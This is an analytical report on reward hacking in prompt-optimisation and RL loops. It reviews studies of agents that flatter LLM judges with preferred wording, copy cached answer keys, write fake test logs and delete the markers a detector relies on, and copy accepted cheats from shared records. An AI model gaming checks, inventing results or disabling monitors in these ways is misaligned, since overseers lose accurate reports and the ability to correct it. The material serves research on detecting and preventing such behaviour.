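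The field report is one person's account of private data, which nobody else can check. All the agents and judges belonged to one model family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Seven of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, so one case changes their pass rates by more than five points. The report is good evidence that these failures can happen in real use, but not of how often they happen.

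In the clearest case of reward hacking, an LLM judge compared the agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in identifying defects, the independent measure, did not change.

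The size of the jump is uncertain. Wahi doesn't give the number of cases behind either percentage, and no suite size in the field report could produce both, so they probably cover different numbers of cases. The judge had also been too strict. In another case, it failed an agent for leaving out a standard phrase, even though the agent had flagged the right clause and given a valid reason. Some of the increase may have come from good explanations that the judge had previously failed. Precision in finding defects can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't measure the quality of the explanations.

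Another optimiser rewrote the instructions of the code-quality judge to bring its scores, from 1 to 5, closer to a set of reference scores. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no scores, and the program that read its answers silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The mean absolute error, the average distance from the reference scores, fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

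A constant score can do well on this measure because most reference scores lie near the middle. If the reference scores for four directories are 2, 3, 3 and 4, a generous judge that returns 4, 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.25. A judge that always returns 3 has an average error of 0.5, but gives no information about which directory is best.

In a third case the reference answers were wrong. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled one agreement compliant even though mandatory tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which would affect every later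 contract with the same problem.

| Case | What the optimiser rewrote | Source of the false gain | Did an LLM judge misjudge the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred wording | The agent's prompt | The judge's preference for certain terms | Yes |
| Missing rubric | A judge's prompt | A default score in the parser | No, it returned no scores |
| Deleted tax rules | The agent's prompt | A wrong reference label | No, it applied the label correctly |

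Of the three, only the preferred wording shows an agent's output exploiting an LLM judge. The other two matter because an optimiser responds to the final score, regardless of which part of the system produced the error.

### Overrated code and underrated answers

Wahi also found three codebases that the code-quality judge had overrated. Nobody had optimised them against the judge, so they are evidence of bias, not reward hacking. One was a backend service that reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it under load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. A user-interface component that never closed its event subscriptions received 4 from the judge and 2 from the expert.

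The third codebase contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a score of 4 and described the error handling as defensive. This assessment addressed the relevant code but got its effect wrong, so an instruction to read more carefully might not have helped. An agent optimised against this judge could raise its score by wrapping the date function in a block that hides every crash.

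Other scoring errors penalised correct work. In one contract, the agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. In another suite, an edit made the agent return its findings as a list instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring program crashed on the new format.

A third scorer compared the passage the agent quoted with the passage a reviewer had marked. It divided the number of words that appeared in both passages by the number that appeared in at least one, and required a result of at least 0.5. If the reviewer marks 40 words and the agent quotes only the 18 of them that matter, the overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, and the answer fails. An optimiser could raise the score by telling the agent to quote more of the surrounding text, but the answer would be no more accurate.

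### Six rounds of repairing the judge

Wahi tried to correct the code-quality judge by rewriting its instructions. After each change, the judge scored all 54 directories again, and Wahi counted how often its score exactly matched the reference score. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the field report.

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
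| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The change in round 6 required the judge to write its reasons before its score, and the rubric's wording stayed the same. A language model writes its answer in order, so any reasons it gives after the score can only justify that score. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than asking it to behave differently.

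The evidence for this is weak. Round 6 produced five more matches than round 5 but only three more than the original instructions, and rounds 2 to 5 differ from the original by at most two. The reference scores are also weak. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so for most of the suite the table measures whether one model agrees with another.

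Wahi tuned a version of the judge on 15 directories, where it matched 80% of the human scores. Across all 54 directories it matched only 51.9%, a drop that Wahi attributes to overfitting. If these were the same 15 directories that the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39 (41%). But a model labelled those 39, so the difference in labels could explain part of the drop.

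Better agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge is harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit, and Wahi did not run an optimiser against the judge from round 6.

### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

Wahi's other response was to take the final decision away from language models. In the redesigned loop, called PROCTOR, one model diagnoses the failures, another drafts an edit and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them has any tools. A separate coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the edit, but only after the following steps:

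1. A program checks the draft. It rejects a draft that adds more than one example, makes more than two changes to the instructions (five for a planned restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the output format.
2. The Teacher reviews the text. It can reject a draft that the program has passed, but it can't rescue one that the program has rejected.
3. The coordinator applies the edit and runs the suite again. It restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

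Larger suites also have held-out cases, which the models that diagnose, draft and review never see. The coordinator records only the overall pass rate on these cases, and warns if that rate doesn't rise when the pass rate on the other cases does.

Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections.

| Reason for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
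| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed a case that no honest agent can pass | 1 |

All six edits that lowered the pass rate had passed the program's checks and the Teacher's review. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Even a model whose only job was to review edits could not reliably tell, without running an edit, whether it would do harm.

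The total of 13 overstates how much reward hacking the checks prevented. The table lists the placeholder as an automatic rejection, but according to the field report's text, only a human audit caught it. The two edits with too many examples occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples while the program allowed one.

None of the 13 rejected edits had raised the judge's score through better wording, and the checks would probably have let such an edit through. The preamble of preferred terms needed no tools, kept the output format and raised the pass rate. Wahi writes that held-out cases reveal gross examples of this problem, but the same judge scores those cases, so the preamble should have raised their pass rate too. Held-out cases can reveal an edit that memorises particular contracts, but detecting one that exploits the judge requires an independent measure, such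 as precision here.

Wahi's best evidence of real improvement has the same limit, because an LLM judge decided whether each case passed. On a suite of 100 contract cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points (two more passes) on the 19 held-out cases. This suggests that the edits worked on new contracts, as assessed by that judge.

The Teacher is another weak point, as Wahi acknowledges. When it rejects a draft, the optimiser can try up to three times and has access to the earlier objections, so the third draft may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. The loop also keeps edits that leave the pass rate unchanged. With 17 test cases, many useless edits would leave it unchanged, so the prompt could fill up with lines that do nothing on those cases but might matter elsewhere.

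The extra reviewing adds little to the total token use. In the run on 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, compared with about 45 million for running the suite.

### The cached answer key

In some of Wahi's early runs, agents scored 100% by copying the expected answers, without persuading any judge or improving at the task. They had access to a folder that still held the results of earlier evaluations, including those answers. An agent would list the files, open the saved results and copy the answer for its current case. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output "this exact string".

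These runs passed all 47 contract cases in one suite, but the pass rate fell to 68.1% after Wahi deleted the saved results and removed the agents' file tools. Pass rates on five other suites fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%. Losing the tools may have made some cases harder even for agents that weren't copying saved answers, so copying may not account for the whole drop. A better judge would not have helped, because the copied answers matched the answer key.

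Wahi discovered the copying through a mistake in the suite. The answer key for one case required the agent to report a full stop in an ordinary preamble as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet the copying agents gave it. Wahi now plants one such case in each suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This works however the agent gets the answer key, even by a route nobody has thought of. But an agent could escape detection by failing the planted case on purpose, and one that merely writes in the judge's preferred style might escape because it fails the case anyway.

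### Agents that edit their own code

An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the code that its evaluators rely on. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang and colleagues started with one simple coding agent and let it produce modified versions of itself for 80 rounds. In each round, the program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read its own test logs, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

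The scorer was a program that ran each benchmark's tests, not an LLM judge. Scores on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The best agent from that run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a separate set of programming tasks, while the original agent scored 14.2%. The search had never used Polyglot, so much of the improvement was probably real.

The agents nevertheless produced false evidence. When the record of a task grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a test command and its results as ordinary text without running anything. One invented log listed six passing tests. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read its own invented logs and concluded that its changes had passed. The benchmark's tests would still have failed a broken patch, so an invented log would not have raised the score there, but an LLM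 judge that saw only the log could easily have accepted it.

Zhang and colleagues then used the same method to try to stop the agents making up tool calls. The agent's code inserted markers into the record whenever it actually used a tool. A program searched for these markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding detected imitation, and up to one more for using tools every time it called the model.

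After 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67 out of 2 and had made real progress, partly by removing invented tool calls from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them. The model still invented tool use, but the detector could no longer find it.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of hacking was more common when the agents could see that code. Hiding it did not prevent the hacking, because the markers the detector depended on were in code that the agents could edit. An agent can defeat even a program, which can't be persuaded, by removing its input. It could do the same to an LLM judge that reads a log produced by the agent's own code. Sakana AI says the complete history of edits made the deletion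 easy to find.

### Cheats that spread through a shared record

Many optimisation loops show a model earlier candidates and their scores so that it can build on them. If some of those candidates cheated, the model may learn how to cheat from them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

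Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions were not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any task the agent couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of code their teammates had submitted. A program usually labelled each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

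Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In live teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Nearly all copied it when it was labelled accepted, and most still did when it was labelled rejected. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

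A more careful reviewer didn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated. Rejecting a cheat didn't remove its working code from the file, so other agents could still read it.

Vaid offers two explanations, and the evidence supports both. Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission, since they often cited it in their reasoning. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The file also shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

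Copying varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found more copying by Claude Opus 4.7 than by GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume one company's models are always safer.

The experiments probably exaggerate how quickly cheating would spread in an ordinary optimisation loop. Cheating was the only way to pass every test, whereas a real archive usually contains honest solutions that score well. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Almost all the labels came from a program, so the results show what happens after a cheat enters the record but not how an agent gets one past an LLM judge.

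*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that on hard tasks, cheating can become more common as agents pass code along a chain, because the code picks up more persuasive justifications. An LLM judge would read those justifications as evidence. The cheats could also survive a step that combined several candidates, although code review reduced the number that reached the final output.

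An archive of earlier candidates resembles Vaid's shared file. In one experiment, Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, which is how a self-improving agent might encounter it, and 72 of 84 agents copied it. A loop that stores a rejected cheat with a low score, as an example of what to avoid, may therefore still spread it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent also starts with its parent's code, so it can inherit a cheat without copying anything itself.

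The obvious precaution is to remove known cheats from what the optimiser reads, but Vaid did not test this. Removing every low-scoring candidate would discard useful ones too. Zhang and colleagues found that the search did worse without an archive, and some ancestors of their best agent scored lower than their own parents. A developer would need to identify the cheats specifically, using a check that the cheats haven't already passed.

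Passing on less of the record may also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved to a new problem in the same conversation with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record already labelled as accepted.

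## Checking the judge by running the code

When an agent reports that "all date tests pass", the judge has to assess whether the claim is true. Running the tests independently of the agent removes the need for that assessment and exposes any claim that the results directly contradict. An optimiser can still exploit gaps in test coverage, just as it exploits a judge's errors.

### Who runs the tests and who can read them

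Developers can arrange testing in three ways. The agent can run the tests itself and report the results to the judge, or a separate process can run either visible tests, which the agent can read while it works, or hidden tests, which the agent never sees. SWE-bench uses hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests for each bug, one that fails on the original code and should pass after the fix, and one that checks that the rest of the project still works.

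The table applies these arrangements to the date bug. It assumes that the hidden tests cover everything the visible ones do.

| False claim | Agent reports the results | Separate process, visible tests | Separate process, hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass", but the agent never ran them and one fails | Survives | Caught | Caught |
| "All tests pass", after the agent weakened a failing test | Survives unless the judge notices the edit | Caught if the process uses the original tests | Caught |
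| "Handles leap years", but the code only returns the answers that the visible tests expect | Survives unless the judge notices the trick | Survives | Caught if the hidden tests use other dates |
| "Handles leap years", but the code accepts 29 February 1900 | Survives unless the judge notices the error | Survives if no test checks 1900 | Survives if no test checks 1900 |
| "Imports now work", but the import program uses an old copy of the function | Survives | Survives if no test runs an import | Survives if no test runs an import |

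The separate process also has to run where the agent can't modify it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) cites an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three coding benchmarks. The official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the agent's patch could modify, then accepted the output.

A patch that fails the tests also has to score 0 overall, whatever the judge thinks of it. Suppose instead that hidden tests are worth 6 points and the judge's reading of the submission is worth 4, which are simply added together. On a bug so hard that all four attempts in a GRPO group fail, every attempt gets 0 for the tests. Only the judge's points then differ, so training reinforces better summaries of broken patches. If failing patches score 0 overall, the four attempts tie and training reinforces none of them. Summaries then affect the ranking only among patches that pass, which is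 much safer if the tests are good.

### Flaws in hidden tests

Hidden tests, which many researchers treat as the measure of true quality, can reject correct code and accept wrong code. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or description.

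The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix fails if it uses a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

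The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems and found about 82 of them broken, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

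Overly strict tests can train an agent against correct fixes. If three attempts fix the Pylint bug under other function names and a fourth happens to use `get_annotation`, training reinforces the fourth and discourages the others. An agent could also remember the name from having seen the official fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could, for some problems, reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description. Hidden tests offer less protection when the agent has already seen the code they were written for.

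Tests that accept wrong code matter more for reward hacking, because an optimiser can exploit them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for such tests by having Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately incorrect patches. Of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, 14 (29%) had tests that accepted at least one incorrect patch. The model succeeded on its first attempt at 9 of these tasks, and on the other 5 after reading the logs of its earlier failures. Incorrect patches also passed on 4 of the 16 R2E-Gym training tasks that gave a clear result.

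OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found fewer tests of this kind. Engineers marked low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%. The two studies used different benchmarks and methods. OpenAI reviewed tasks that a filter had flagged, whereas Rajan searched for a patch that would get past the tests. An optimiser also searches, so Rajan's figure is probably the better guide to what it could find.

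Rajan also compared the results of 134 models and agents on the same 49 tasks. Among tasks of similar difficulty, their pass rates averaged 14 points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the rest. This gap is consistent with agents submitting wrong patches that the weak tests accept, but it doesn't prove that they did, because all 14 weak tasks come from two projects, Astropy and Django, and anything unusual about those projects would affect all 134 results in the same way.

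### Optimising against a program

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revise code to raise a score calculated by a program rather than an LLM judge. The agents could see their results on a public set of evaluations, and the researchers measured real improvement on a separate set. On Kernel-Bench, where the task is to speed up small programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimisations raised the public score without improving performance on the separate set. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, 46.8% did.

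The share of runs with such empty gains rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks, because the definition covers any gain that fails to carry over. In either case, a developer who watched only the public score would have kept code that was no better. The researchers also tried having the agent criticise its own work, at random or after a large jump in the score. This reduced the problem by 17 to 19 points in some Kernel-Bench settings, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some cases.

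Keeping the second set separate revealed the problem. If the developer had used it to choose between versions, it would have become part of the score. Each result an optimiser receives gives it some information about a hidden test, even if the agent never sees the test.

Exposure works the same way for tests as for judges. Suppose 20% of an agent's patches treat every fourth year as a leap year, and no hidden test checks 1900. The tests will accept any of these patches that are otherwise correct. With 256 attempts per training step, up to about 51 wrong patches are rewarded each time, and training gives the agent no incentive to learn the full leap-year rule.

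### Tests and checkers written by a model

Most tasks come without hidden tests, and writing them is slow. A developer could ask a model to write them instead. Rajan tried this to repair 11 tasks that had weak tests. A model wrote new tests meant to fail the incorrect patches, and an LLM judge read each test and decided whether it would work. According to the judge, this repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

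Rajan then ran eight of the tests that the judge had approved. Only one behaved as the judge had predicted. Six failed on the known correct patch, and the test runner couldn't load the eighth. The model had written one of the six as if `escape()`, which converts special characters into HTML codes, did the reverse. The judge had reasoned about what each test would check, but missed this error.

The solution was a gate that runs every new test on the correct patch and discards those that fail. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the gate rejected 65 (62%). The remaining tests repaired 3 of the 11 tasks. Letting the model try again after a rejection raised the number of repaired tasks to 9. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds of test.

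Even the figure of 9 depends partly on the judge. The gate runs each test on the correct patch, but the judge still reads the test to decide whether it would catch the incorrect one. Running the test on both patches would show whether it does. The gate also needs a patch already known to be correct, which a developer working on a new bug doesn't have.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write checkers without that help. An agent receives the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, and writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any solution. The researchers then tested the programs on 4,993 held-out solutions across 222 tasks, including several valid ways of doing each task, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

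| | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (highest overall score) | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Range across 19 models | 21.1% to 70.2% | 79.2% to 96.3% | 0.8% to 13.6% |

Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. On the 47 bug-fixing tasks, the checkers accepted an average of only 40.2% of valid patches. For 17 of the 19 models, they accepted none of the attacks on these tasks, but a checker that rejects everything also accepts no attacks. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, checkers that rejected every solution to a task caused 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections.

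Some of these checkers enforced rules that weren't in the task. For one bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, two checkers rejected any patch that changed a folder containing the code for 3D plots, although a valid fix could change it. The agent had tested its checkers on sample solutions, but those all edited other folders, and more samples like them wouldn't have exposed the mistake. For the date bug, a checker might similarly reject a correct fix in the import program because it only accepts changes to the date module.

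A checker that rejects everything gives all attempts the same score, so GRPO gives the agent nothing to learn from that task. A checker that accepts only some correct fixes teaches the agent to write fixes the way the checker's author expected. Neither rewards broken code, so a strict checker carries less risk of reward hacking than a lenient one, but it can waste much of the training.

Official checkers tend to err in the other direction. While building the benchmark, Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of 267 tasks because of defects in their source material. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

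*Veritas* is a system for writing better checkers. It gives the model that writes the checker an exact description of the evidence the checker will receive, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles, such as accepting correct work whatever form it takes. If the record of the agent's actions conflicts with the final state of the environment, the checker relies on the final state. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, but the database will show whether the booking still exists. In one customer-service task, a rival system's checker accepted that the agent had verified a customer's identity because the conversation contained a date of birth. The *Veritas* checker rejected the same run because the database had no record of an identity check.

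Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With the same underlying model, *Veritas* beat seven general coding systems on all four benchmarks that had official checkers. Its lead was small on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, where it scored 0.720 and the best alternative scored 0.693. A second run of *Veritas* scored 0.741, so chance could account for much of the difference. Its checkers were still too strict, accepting only 45% of the official solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

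*Veritas* has not yet supplied the score in an optimisation loop, a test that Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Most of the solutions they used were constructed examples, such as an official solution with a line missing, and an agent under optimisation would produce less obvious failures.

### How well judges do by reading

A judge that reads code can detect things that tests miss. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared the two on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder with some of the tests and the script that ran them, and could read or edit both. The researchers hid up to 30% of each problem's tests. An LLM judge read the problem and the final code, but not the agent's summary, and classified the solution as legitimate, a heuristic or reward hacking. A heuristic was code that worked on many inputs but didn't solve the general problem, such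 as a program that calculates the answer for small inputs and prints 0 for large ones.

Gabor and colleagues describe the judges as highly effective on unambiguous problems. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on those problems and missed no known cases of reward hacking, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. But only four of the 12 cases of reward hacking in the set used to compare judges were on unambiguous problems, according to the paper's breakdown by agent. The researchers also reviewed only solutions that at least one method had flagged, apart from some spot checks, so they could have missed cheating that no method detected.

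Hidden tests detected little cheating that the judges had missed. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

| What the solution turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| Heuristic | 3 |
| Honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
| Honest solution that missed an unusual case | 1 |

The hidden tests could not distinguish the honest solutions from cheats, so failing a hidden test was weak evidence of cheating. GPT-5 classified those honest solutions correctly. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

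Hidden tests are still necessary. Gabor and colleagues asked whether the agent had cheated, but a developer choosing between patches mainly wants to know whether the code works. An agent can write a date function without cheating and still produce one that crashes on 29 February, which a hidden test will reject. Contest problems are also short and self-contained. The researchers note that other studies have had less success with judges, and that one found them substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

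Raghavendra and colleagues use an agent that explores the codebase before writing rubrics. They compared judges with tests as ways to choose patches for real bugs. Two models each made 16 attempts at every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and each method then chose one patch per problem.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B: problems solved | Qwen3-Coder: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
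| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| LLM judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| LLM judge with a repository-specific rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Reading with a rubric worked better than running model-written tests. Rajan's results suggest this is partly because a test that fails on correct code can't help select it. But the comparison didn't include tests written by the project's developers, so it doesn't show that reading is better than execution in general. *R2E-Gym* also got its best results by combining reading with execution.

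The rubric scores agreed well with the hidden tests, with a passing patch scoring higher than a failing one about 89% of the time. In some of the disagreements, the tests may have been wrong. When a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise unhelpful. This is only weak evidence that the tests were wrong, because it is one model's opinion of another model's criteria.

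### Using a cheating detector in training

The judges in *EVILGENIE* and the rubric experiment graded outputs from agents that had never trained against them. A judge's high score on such a fixed set is weak evidence of how well it will work in training, because training makes whatever the judge wrongly accepts more common. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by putting cheating detectors into the training process.

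The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on programming problems. An output earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The environment had a loophole that let a submission replace the function that ran the tests. With no detector, cheating solutions outnumbered correct ones in all ten training runs. The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a detector flagged an output. One detector was an LLM judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.

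Most runs still ended in cheating. The researchers closed the loophole and tested how well the models could program. Models trained with the judge did slightly better than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse. Both groups did far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping a share of the correct verdicts. Simulated detectors that were 70% and 90% accurate did at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. The simulated errors are random, so the model has nothing to exploit, whereas a real detector also has biases.

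The detector's accuracy still matters because of the size of the rewards. When cheating began to spread, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points before penalties, while a cheat earned 3.5. A detector with accuracy a subtracts an average of 3a points from a cheat and 3(1 − a) from an honest attempt.

| Simulated detector | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
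|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 82.5% accurate | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |

With these rewards, an honest attempt scores higher on average than cheating once the detector's accuracy exceeds 1 − p/2, where p is the share of problems that the model can solve honestly. At a solve rate of 20%, the detector has to be more than 90% accurate, but at 49% it needs only about 76%. Easier problems should therefore reduce cheating, and they did, with only 60% of runs on an easier set ending in cheating even without a detector. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw agents exploit a judge only on hard problems.

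A developer can also filter out flagged outputs instead of penalising them, so that they have no effect on the update. The same group had earlier compared the two methods on the same loophole, with only three runs per setting. With a perfect detector, either method almost eliminated cheating, and the model programmed at least as well as one trained without the loophole. With less accurate detectors, programming performance fell under both methods. With equally accurate detectors, performance was about two points higher with filtering than with penalties, but cheating took over in four of the filtered runs and only one of the penalised runs.

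Both differences have plausible causes. A penalty wrongly applied to an honest solution discourages everything in it, including the good code, whereas a filter only discards the solution. But filtering also leaves fewer outputs in each update, so a cheat that gets past the detector has more influence.

In the longer and more numerous runs of the 2026 study, filtering with the probe helped only by stopping the model from shifting its internal activations to avoid detection, and some runs still cheated by exploiting errors that the probe already made. Filtering with the LLM judge brought no benefit. Light penalties did not stop cheating at all. Heavier penalties reduced it, but when the penalty was proportional to the detector's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of the runs with a probe ended up producing almost only wrong answers. Penalties can also remove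 the visible signs of cheating without stopping it.

Wong and colleagues tried four judges that were about equally accurate on the fixed set before training. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, and the resulting models programmed better, solving 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 but hurt GLM 5.1.

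The researchers then combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging outputs and easier prompts in a task where the model wrote short biographies. The model had learned to invent facts because it was rewarded for detail. The original judge had no effect on this, but the new set-up reduced the rate of biographies with invented facts by 86 percentage points compared with training without a judge. However, Wong and colleagues write that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

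Checking the trained model with a different judge might not reveal reward hacking. In three of the programming runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3 judge used in training fell by 43%. Three other judges, which the model had never trained against, lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same outputs. Another judge can share the training judge's weaknesses, so a developer should also run the final code on hidden tests.
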